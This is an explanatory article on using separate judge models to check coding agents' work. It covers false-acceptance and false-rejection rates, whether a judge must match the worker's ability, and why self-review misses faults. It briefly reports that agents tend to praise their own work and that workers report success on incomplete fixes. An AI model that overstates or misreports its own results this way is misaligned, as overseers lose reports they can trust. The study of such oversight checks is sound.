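# Separate judge agents for checking the output of coding agents: how capable the judge must be, and what goes wrong when a model grades its own work

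## What a judge agent is and how its mistakes are counted

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit the files in a software project, run commands and report that the job is done. A judge agent is a second model, or the same model in a new session, that receives the task and the finished code and accepts or rejects the code. The agent that wrote the code is called the worker.

Teams add judges largely because agents now produce code faster than people can read it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams with high AI adoption. A judge takes over some of that reading, but it is also a language model, so it accepts some bad code and rejects some good code. Anyone who relies on it needs to know how often it makes each mistake.

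### From request to verdict

A small task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, shows where the judge comes in. Django, a Python framework for building websites, used to accept usernames that ended in a line break. The pattern it checked usernames against ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the spot just before a final line break. The official fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text. It made this change twice, because Django has separate validators for ASCII and Unicode usernames, a few lines apart in the same file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the fix in full.

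Suppose a worker receives this bug report. It corrects the faulty pattern in the ASCII validator but overlooks the other validator. It runs the project's existing tests, the only ones available to it, and they pass, as they did before the fix. The worker reports success. Its patch (the set of changed lines) looks right, but the bug remains in the other validator.

The judge checks the change after the worker's report and before the change is merged into the main code. How much it can notice depends on what it receives. In their experiment, Shen and colleagues gave the judge the text of the bug report and the whole repository with the patch applied. It could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests. They withheld the tests that would later score the patch, the official fix and all of the worker's messages, and they cut off internet access so that the judge could not look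 up the fix. In the prompt, they told it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. It could comment on style in its feedback but could not reject a patch over it.

Many judges get much less, and the most limited see only the diff, a listing of the changed lines with a little text around them. A diff of the half-finished Django patch would show the corrected pattern but probably not the uncorrected one further down. A judge that can open the file would see both, and one that can run code could try a Unicode name with a line break in it. Judging code only by reading it, whether a diff or a whole project, is called static review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier attempts at automated review worked from the diff, perhaps with some brief context. It also reports that GPT-5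 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the repository and could run code.

Withholding the worker's conversation serves a different purpose, which is to keep the judge from starting out with the worker's mistakes. The Django worker, for example, wrote in effect that it had found the faulty pattern and fixed it, and a judge that read this would start from the same wrong belief. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code therefore recommends a reviewer that gets the diff and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. This is fresh-session review, in which the judge works in a new session that has not seen the conversation in which the code was written, but may be the same model. Cross-model review uses a different model from the one that wrote the code. GitHub (2026) does this in the command-line version of its Copilot assistant, pairing GPT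 sessions with a Claude critic and Claude sessions with a GPT critic.

A separate judge model may still see the work only through the worker's transcript. In Claude Code, the `/goal` command lets a user set a condition such as "all tests pass". After every turn, a small, fast model decides whether the condition holds, and the worker continues if it doesn't. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model reads the condition and the worker's conversation but can't run commands or open files. If the Django worker's transcript shows a passing test run, the model will decide that the condition holds and won't catch the forgotten validator.

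### How a judge differs from the checks already in place

Software teams had many ways to check code before judge agents, including test suites and static analysers. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run the code on an input and compare the result with an expected one. It should give the same result every time and costs almost nothing to rerun, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. A static analyser, or linter, scans code for patterns that its fixed rules forbid. Despite the name, it has little to do with static review, because it doesn't take the task into account, and both versions of the Django pattern are legal Python. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction for the critic inside Jules, Google's coding agent. The critic compares the code with the intent behind it and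 doesn't need a reference solution.

A judge agent's job is closest to that of a human reviewer, but a human colleague may also remember why an odd-looking line is there or what the customer said last week. The colleague also comes away understanding the change. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) lists this understanding, along with finding defects, as a reason developers review code. A model's verdict doesn't improve anyone on the team's understanding of the code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, when it is only one of several safeguards.

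The same model may do both the worker's final check and the judge's, but the two checks differ in when they happen and what the model knows at the time. In a system for building whole applications that Anthropic described in March 2026, the worker had to assess each chunk of work before handing it over. A separate evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. Anthropic said it added the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work when asked about it. This habit is close to what researchers call self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others.

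### Three uses of a verdict

A judge can act as a gate that blocks a change. Shen and colleagues work on an agent system, Trust My Bot, that puts every push of new code through such a gate. The Anthropic evaluator was also a gate, and it failed any work that fell below the hard threshold for even one criterion. A gate's yes-or-no verdict matters more than its reasons, because only the verdict decides whether the change goes through.

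A judge can also send the change back with comments, and most of the value is then in the reasons it gives. The critic in Jules flags problems but does not fix them. The worker revises the patch, and the critic may review it again, until it has nothing further to flag. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, GitHub's critic can read the code but not edit it, and it sorts its comments into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. It has less power than the critic in Jules because the worker decides what to do about every comment, including the blocking issues. Comments carry a risk that a bare verdict does not, because the worker may follow bad advice. Anthropic's guide warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that addressing all of them leads to needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot occur.

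The last use of a judge is to choose among several attempts at the same task. In December 2025 the code editor Cursor added a judge that waits until all parallel agents have finished, then recommends one solution and explains the choice. Grading every attempt too harshly does no harm here as long as the attempts are in the right order, but equal grades give no basis for choosing, even if they are fair. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that an ordinary judge giving whole-number grades produced ties in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and they built a method that uses finer scores.

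Researchers compare a chooser's picks with random picks and with those of a perfect chooser. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), for instance, does this with 16 attempts at each task and a perfect chooser that knows the scoring tests. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from the whole leaderboard and found that a perfect chooser would have solved 98.9% of the tasks. Real judges are much less reliable. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their own judge scored the successful one higher 78.3% of the time when it combined three grading criteria. Even a perfect chooser fails when all the attempts are wrong, a problem that a gate could have reported.

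### Hidden tests, and labels that are wrong

Counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing which changes are correct. Most experiments use hidden tests to determine this, which neither the worker nor the judge sees. Each task in SWE-bench Verified has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed, while tests in the second pass both before and after, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The worker gets only the bug report and the code, and OpenAI counts a task as solved if every test in both sets passes.

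Hidden tests check only a few of the practically endless possible inputs. If the hidden test for the Django bug used only ASCII names, the half-finished patch would count as solved. This happens often. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by adding tests for code that the old ones never exercised, and by deliberately generating wrong patches and writing tests to expose them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. A code change that passes the available tests but fails stricter ones is called a plausible-but-wrong patch. A judge's job is to catch these patches, since ordinary tests already catch the rest.

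Stricter tests can err in the other direction, by rejecting correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 in which the new tests required some peculiarity of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests. The original benchmark has the same fault. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, a hidden test imports a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails at the import. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because tasks that a model keeps failing are more likely to have bad tests.

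OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that cover too little to catch incomplete fixes.

Errors in the labels are counted as the judge's errors. Accepting a good patch that was labelled wrong counts as a false acceptance, and rejecting a defective program that was labelled correct counts as a false rejection. Farrag found such label errors while repeating an earlier experiment on short programs. The released tests for one collection of exercises defined their checks but never called them, so every program that loaded had "passed", including 252 buggy ones. Farrag made what repairs were possible and ran six models as judges. When asked for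 a verdict alone, they rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. Counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 programs that were still labelled correct, and fixing those labels lowered the rate to 3.7%. The lower figure is probably slightly too favourable to the judges, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that some judge had rejected, and Farrag uses it only as a check on the main result. Shen and colleagues avoided that bias by rechecking all 90 of their labels, whatever the judge had said. They changed eleven, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

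### Two rates and one score

A false acceptance is wrong code that the judge passes, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* items that it accepts. A false rejection is correct code that the judge fails, and the false-rejection rate is the share of *correct* items that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, and a judge can be excellent on one and dreadful on the other. (Accepting everything brings false rejection down to zero.)

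Papers use different names for a judge's mistakes. Shen and colleagues write "false success" and "false alarm". Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive case, so their "false positive" is buggy code that the judge accepts. For people who think of a judge as a bug detector, a false positive is correct code that the judge flags as buggy.

Youden's J folds the two rates into one number:

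$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, while a judge that flips a coin, accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0. Some papers instead report balanced agreement (or balanced accuracy), and J is twice that value minus one.

Now take 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong and 80 correct, and give them to two invented judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
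|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes rejected, of 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Correct changes rejected, of 80 | 4 | 40 |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| False-rejection rate | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Correct among the accepted | 76 of 86 (88%) | 40 of 41 (98%) |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two judges have the same score but behave very differently. Without a judge, 80% of the accepted changes would be correct. Judge A raises that to 88% and rejects few correct changes, while Judge B raises it to 98% but rejects half of the correct changes.

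The choice between the judges depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Judge A accepts nine more wrong changes than Judge B, and Judge B rejects 36 more correct ones. Judge B is therefore the better choice only if accepting a wrong change does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That threshold depends on the mix of work, which here is 80 correct changes to 20 wrong ones. If only five changes in a hundred were wrong, the threshold for the same two judges would be nineteen times, so a strict judge gets harder to justify as the worker gets better.

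The share of incoming patches that are wrong also affects how likely an accepted patch is to be correct. Shen and colleagues measured a false-acceptance rate of 0.47 and a false-rejection rate of 0.06 for Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, similar to Judge A's rates. They used its default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons and checks before it answers. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, 90.9% of the patches this judge accepts are correct. If half are wrong, only 66.6% of the accepted patches are correct.

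Practitioners disagree about how to weight the two kinds of mistake. Shen and colleagues hold that, for a gate, accepting a wrong patch usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one, so J, which counts the two rates equally, may be the wrong measure. Trębacz and colleagues, whose reviewer writes comments for human programmers, chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. But they accept an over-sensitive judge for the automatic checks that OpenAI uses while training its models. The two positions are compatible because a false rejection annoys a person, while a machine can try again.

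Companies that already offer judge agents have made quite different guesses about what a judge needs. Claude Code's `/goal` uses a small, fast model to make the decision, which makes sense if checking code takes less ability than writing it. OpenAI's reviewer uses the same underlying model as its coding agent. GitHub requires a model from another family and says the second opinion takes extra time and model usage. These arrangements cannot all be the best for the same work. They leave open how capable the judge must be relative to the worker, how separate the two must be in session or in model, and how much more money is spent and good work sent back for each additional wrong patch caught.

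## Does checking code take less ability than writing it?

One simple argument is that checking code takes as much ability as writing it. A judge can identify wrong code only if it can work out what correct code would be, which requires being able to write it. A model weaker than the worker can't write what the worker can, so it can't judge the worker's code. If this is correct, every team must pay for a judge at least as capable as its worker.

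Both premises are false for some code and true for other code, so the useful question is when each one holds.

### One bad input is enough to reject

Here is a faulty Python function for the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, the largest number that divides both:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while a % b != 0:
        b = a % b
    return b
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder after dividing `a` by `b`. At each step the loop should also replace `a` with the old `b`, but the programmer forgot this. The function still gets many pairs right. For 12 and 8, the remainder is 4, which divides 12, so the function correctly returns 4. For 8 and 5, however, `b` goes from 5 to 3 to 2, and the function returns 2, which is wrong because 2 doesn't divide 5.

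A judge that traces this input can tell that the result is wrong from one condition in the task, that the result must divide both numbers. It doesn't need to know Euclid's algorithm, which the function implements incorrectly, or that the right answer is 1. Detecting an error can therefore take much less knowledge than finding the correct answer.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines such a refutation formally. A claim has conditions $\mathcal{H}$ on the input and a proposition $\mathcal{P}$ that should hold whenever the conditions do. A counterexample is an input $x^*$ that satisfies $\mathcal{H}$ but not $\mathcal{P}$. Here $\mathcal{H}$ requires two positive integers, $\mathcal{P}$ is that the function returns their greatest common divisor, and the pair (8, 5) is a counterexample.

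Many tasks break down into conditions that a judge can check one at a time. For example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers must divide both, and no larger number can do so. A function that always returned 1 would meet the first condition but fail the second on 8 and 4. A judge that can run code can also write a slow, simple version of the function, which tries every candidate from the smaller number downwards, and compare the two on every pair below 1,000. This requires the judge to write a correct solution, but not an efficient one. Running code can also make up for missing knowledge. A judge that doesn't remember what a dollar sign matches in a Python regular expression can test the pattern on a username that ends in a line break.

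The hard part of checking code is often finding an input that makes it fail. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They favoured programs that had passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and removed those that random inputs would expose. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Its success rate was still only 9.3% when the researchers also gave it a correct solution, so its main problem was evidently not a lack of the right answer.

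Newer models do much better on a similar task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent programs that passed one set of tests but failed a stricter one. Using DeepSeek V3.2, the agent found inputs that made 64.8% of them fail. (The programs differ from those in the earlier study, so the two figures are only a rough measure of progress.) With the model's reasoning switched off, the rate fell to 23.8%. Models that are about equally good at solving problems can differ in how well they break wrong programs. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 78.4% and 78.6% of problems, but broke 51.4% and 35.7% of the wrong programs. A verified solution gave these agents the correct output for every input they tried, which is an advantage over a judge at work.

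### Accepting means ruling out every fault

A judge can reject a program after finding one bad input, but to accept it, the judge has to be confident about all the inputs it did not try. With the half-finished Django patch, a judge might try an ASCII username with a line break at the end, see Django correctly reject it, and pass the patch. The fix is tiny, and almost any current model could write it, but this judge did not consider that there might be a second validator. A weak judge's typical mistake with a strong worker is to accept code because it found nothing wrong.

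A judge can also reject correct code because it misreads the task. Suppose the worker fixes the function above so that it works for all positive integers. A judge tries 5 and 0, gets a division error and rejects the code, although the task never included zero.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models invent requirements like this when they write tests. The researchers had the same models judge finished programs and write test suites for the same tasks. As judges, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines the share of correct programs a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Their test suites, however, accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The researchers then kept the test inputs but replaced each wrong expected output with a reference program's output. The repaired suites still caught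 94% of the wrong programs, so the models had picked good inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs.

This result supports part of the capability argument. To work out an expected output, a judge has to produce the right answer for that input, and a judge that can't will reject good code. The models in the main experiments wrote their test suites in one go, without reasoning first. Adding reasoning cut the difference between judging and test-writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1.

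### Being able to answer does not make a good judge

If judging an answer depended on being able to produce it, a model should judge well on the questions it can answer and badly on the rest. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested this with 11 judge models and 21 question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and writing. Each judge answered the questions itself and separately marked weaker models' answers as correct or incorrect.

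Across whole datasets, models that were better at answering questions were also better at judging answers, but most of that link disappeared at the level of single questions. For each judge, the researchers measured the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it. They controlled for whether the judged answer was right, because the judges leaned towards accepting answers and so did well on right ones whatever they knew. Of the 33 correlations they report, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

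On MMLU Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.60 at spotting wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, and 0.31 on questions it had got wrong. Being able to answer a question helped, though part of the difference may be that the second group of questions was harder. But the model still missed about 40% of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, so a judge can fail to use knowledge it has.

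The researchers then had each judge use its own answer as a reference when it marked the other model's answer. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. This is roughly what one would expect, since a judge that compares an answer with its own will usually be right when its own is right. A higher correlation doesn't mean better judging, however. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker models rejected correct answers that differed from their own wrong ones. For code, this suggests asking a judge to sketch its own solution first only if that solution would probably be right. The capability argument therefore depends partly on the judge's method, and applies better to a judge that compares solutions than to one that looks for violated conditions.

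### The generation-verification gap

A more direct way to test the argument is to pair judges and generators of different strengths and measure how much each judge helps. (A generator is any model that produces answers, including a worker.) Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the measure that much of this research uses, the generation-verification gap. Let $U(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator $f$. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns the scores into weights, so that better-scored answers count for more. The gap is the improvement in average quality:

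$$\text{gap}(f,g) = U\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - U(f)$$

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected ones get 0. The gap is then the share of correct answers among those accepted minus the share among all answers. It measures the improvement from using the judge and, despite its name, doesn't compare a model's skill at verifying with its skill at generating.

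A generator that is right 99% of the time leaves room for a gap of only one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible and averages the results:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \text{average over questions of } \frac{U\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - U(f)}{U_{\max} - U(f)}$$

The invented Judges A and B from the previous section have the same Youden's J, but Judge A has a gap of 8.4 points and Judge B has one of 17.6. The relative gaps are 0.42 and 0.88 if all the changes count as answers to one question. The gap does not penalise Judge B for rejecting half of the correct changes, which is fair if the worker can easily try again but misleading otherwise.

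Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems with models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The smallest models solved some of the problems, but judging their own answers did not improve their results. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train the model. When the generator and judge were different models, the gap grew with the strength of the judge and shrank with the strength of the generator. A smaller judge did not reliably improve a larger generator's answers.

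The kind of task mattered too. On factual trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model tested, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Large Sudoku grids are hard to fill in and, in theory, easy to check, but even on small four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained anything, because the others couldn't carry out the check reliably. Qwen2-72B, which got 8.8% of its answers right before filtering, had a gap of 17 percentage points.

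Checking code involves both applying rules and knowing facts. A judge can check a proposed common divisor against the rule that it must divide both numbers, much as it would check a Sudoku solution. But to check a Python regular expression that contains a dollar sign, a judge that only reads the code must already know what the dollar sign matches. A judge that can run code can try to find out by experiment, which is one reason to let it do so.

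### Stronger workers make subtler mistakes

The gap shrinks for strong generators because their mistakes are harder to catch, which matters for anyone replacing a worker with a newer model. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Some of that rise may be because the judge and the stronger generator belong to the same family, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend. Weak models often contradicted themselves in ways that were easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it.

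The same study supports the worry about misreading. Judges often worked out their own solution to compare with the one they were checking. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution.

A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems a weak judge was already good at recognising correct answers, and on the hardest problems even a strong judge helped little. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also narrowed as the generators got stronger, but mainly because neither judge was then adding much, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the cheap judge is good enough. Paying for a stronger judge may do more good when the generator is a cheaper model. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

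Judges trained on older models' work can also be less accurate when they grade newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models by each of three methods to pick the correct answer from a pair. They trained the judges on answers from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and tested them on answers from newer generators, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine combinations of model and method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

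Some of the lost accuracy came from unfamiliar answers rather than subtler mistakes. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer answers did *worse* on the older, weaker generators' answers than on the newer ones. Retraining also recovered accuracy without making the judge any larger. A team that trains its own judge should therefore expect to retrain it after changing the worker. The study doesn't show whether a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge also loses accuracy when the worker changes.

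None of these pairing studies used code, their judges couldn't run anything, and their models are much weaker than today's workers. The studies give good reason to expect that stronger judges help and that stronger workers are harder to judge, but they don't show that a judge must be as capable as the worker. On real Django patches, the stronger judge was only modestly better. At high effort, Shen and colleagues measured false-acceptance rates of 0.45 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for the much cheaper Haiku 5.5.

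### The worker has already removed the faults it can see

How well a judge does depends on which faults it has to find, as well as on its general ability. Before the worker reports success, it reads its code, runs tests and fixes what it finds, so the faults that remain are mostly those it is bad at noticing. The same model is therefore poorly suited to judging that code, even if it is completely fair to its own work.

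An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a worker's first drafts contain 100 faults, 60 of one kind and 40 of another. The worker notices 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it finds and fixes 58 faults, leaving 6 of the first kind and 36 of the second. Another model notices half of each kind.

| | Same model as the worker | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the original 100 faults | 58 | 50 |
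| Found among the 42 that remain | 9 | 21 |

The other model would find fewer of the original faults than the worker, but it finds more than twice as many of those that reach the judge. The example assumes that the worker's second check is a fresh attempt with the same chances of success. If the worker repeated exactly the same checks, it would find none of the remaining faults.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, none of them in coding, models gained least from judging their own answers, and the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain from judging themselves. The researchers' explanation is that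 a model that already checks itself while solving leaves little for a second check to find. They compared only four model families, so the evidence is suggestive. The study also found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own, so selection is probably not the only cause.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working on command-line tasks tried to verify 99.5% of their complete solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but many wrong solutions remained. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. Some of the agents' tests checked the right behaviour but expected the wrong result.

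A coding agent's test can have the same error as its code, and rerunning the test won't help in that case. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions from agents writing finite-element programs, which simulate physical structures. It found that in 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's own reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error.

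*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), however, found no shared errors in a study with a strong worker and precise specifications, though the worker's tests had gaps. In a document service, the worker correctly tied certain request keys to the user but never tested this. When the experimenters planted a fault that tied the keys to the login session instead, the faulty code passed all of the worker's tests. An independent verifier caught the fault.

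Self-judging can still find faults when the worker's first check was careless or its repairs failed. The terminal agents repaired only 49.4% of the wrong solutions that their checks had correctly exposed, so a worker may hand over faults that it is able to detect. A second session of the same model could catch those faults, but fewer will remain if the worker checks and repairs its code more thoroughly.

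## Tests of judges on short programs

QuixBugs, a collection of 40 small algorithms with known bugs, includes a recursive function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The correct version passes `b` and `a % b` to the next call. The buggy version passes them in the opposite order, so `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which keeps calling itself with the same arguments.

In a paired test, a judge receives the same task in two separate requests, once with a correct program and once with a buggy one, and has to accept the correct program and reject the buggy one. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything gets only half of the answers right. The test also measures how often the judge accepts buggy programs and how often it rejects correct ones on the same tasks. It takes little compute because the programs are short and the judge usually reads them without running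 them, so researchers have been able to try it on many models, large and small.

### Judges that rejected most correct programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen used 737 pairs from three collections of Python exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged every program under three prompts. With one prompt, the model only had to answer whether the code met the requirement. With another, it also had to give a short explanation. With the longest, it had to give an explanation and a corrected program whenever it answered no.

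Averaged over models and collections, the judges rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix. The false-acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Youden's J dropped from 0.47 to 0.31, so the longer prompt made the judges stricter but worse at telling good programs from bad ones. GPT-4o changed most, with its false-rejection rate on HumanEval rising from 26.2% to 73.2%.

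Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the judges gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would show the error. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

### The same programs with better labels

In November 2026 Farrag repeated the experiment with six current models from six companies. At least two of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, are lighter versions of stronger models. All six judged the original programs under the original prompts, as well as Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. None could run code.

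Farrag found other faults in the data besides the uncalled MBPP tests. MBPP's 533 pairs cover only 91 tasks, so each correct program appears about six times and one bad label counts against a judge repeatedly. Eight supposedly correct programs, which accounted for 46 of the pairs, failed stricter tests. More than half of the distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of these matched an apparently correct program, so a judge that followed its instructions and accepted them lost marks.

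Other errors were in the programs themselves. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. This program passed the strictest tests available, and Farrag removed it only after checking it against the written task. Farrag later checked programs that judges had rejected and found 39 more defective ones. A judge had already identified the defect in 29 of them.

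The table shows the share of correct programs that the judges rejected, first with different models and then with better labels.

| | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, same labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stricter tests, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed labels settled against the written task | 3.7% | 5.9% |

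With the explain-and-fix prompt, the rate fell by 54.8 points from the first row to the last. About three-quarters of that drop came between the first two rows, where the labels and scoring stayed the same, so bad labels can't explain that part. Better models are the most likely reason, though the sampling settings and system prompt also changed. Most of the remaining 14.4 points probably came from better labels, although Farrag also added Java programs and changed how answers were counted. Farrag did not rescore the original models' answers, so it is unclear how much lower their 60.7% rate would have been with good labels.

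On the final labels, the judges accepted 1.0% of buggy programs with the short prompt, which asked only for a verdict, and 0.8% with the long prompt, which also asked for an explanation and a fix. J was about 0.95 for the short prompt and 0.93 for the long one. The false-rejection rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%, respectively, if programs that fail only at extreme numbers, such as those too large for a Java integer, count as correct.

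Asking for more still made the judges stricter, but it caused far fewer extra rejections of correct code than in the original study. Suppose a team submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. By Farrag's estimate, either prompt would catch 9.9 of the buggy programs. The longer prompt would reject about two more correct programs than the shorter one, but it would also produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. That makes it worthwhile for a judge that sends work back with comments, but a gate that uses only the verdict gains almost nothing from it. Even with these low error rates, about a third of the programs rejected under the longer prompt would be correct, because correct programs are so much more common than buggy ones.

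### Checking a judge's objection by running code

Jin and Chen proposed using the judge's own fix to check its objection. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs. It accepts the original if both pass and behave identically, since the objection then had no substance, or if the original passes and the fix fails. Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%.

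When Farrag reran the filter with the newer judges, it reversed only 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, partly because many of the other rejections were justified. In 64 cases, the program and the fix gave different outputs for an input that the task allowed, and in 57 of those the task supported the fix.

Letting the judge run code did not automatically help either. Farrag gave 300 of the Python programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and could run Python. Codex caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the 143 labelled correct, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six judges without tools. Some of those 143 were probably defective. In 168 of the 171 reviews where Codex used commands, it ran only its own fix in place of the submitted program, so it did not test its claim that the original was broken. A judge that can run code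 should be asked for an input on which the *submitted* program fails.

### Size, reasoning and misleading comments

Earlier work is much less encouraging about both small and large judges. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight models on 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same models. The smallest, DeepSeek Coder, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct functions from wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones, a J of only 0.22.

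Size mattered less once models could reason at length before answering. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to programming-contest problems, so guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, scored 59.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did, scored 82.1%. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.6% and beat two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically as judges. Choosing between two answers is easier than deciding whether a single program is correct. Even so, swapping the order of the answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points.

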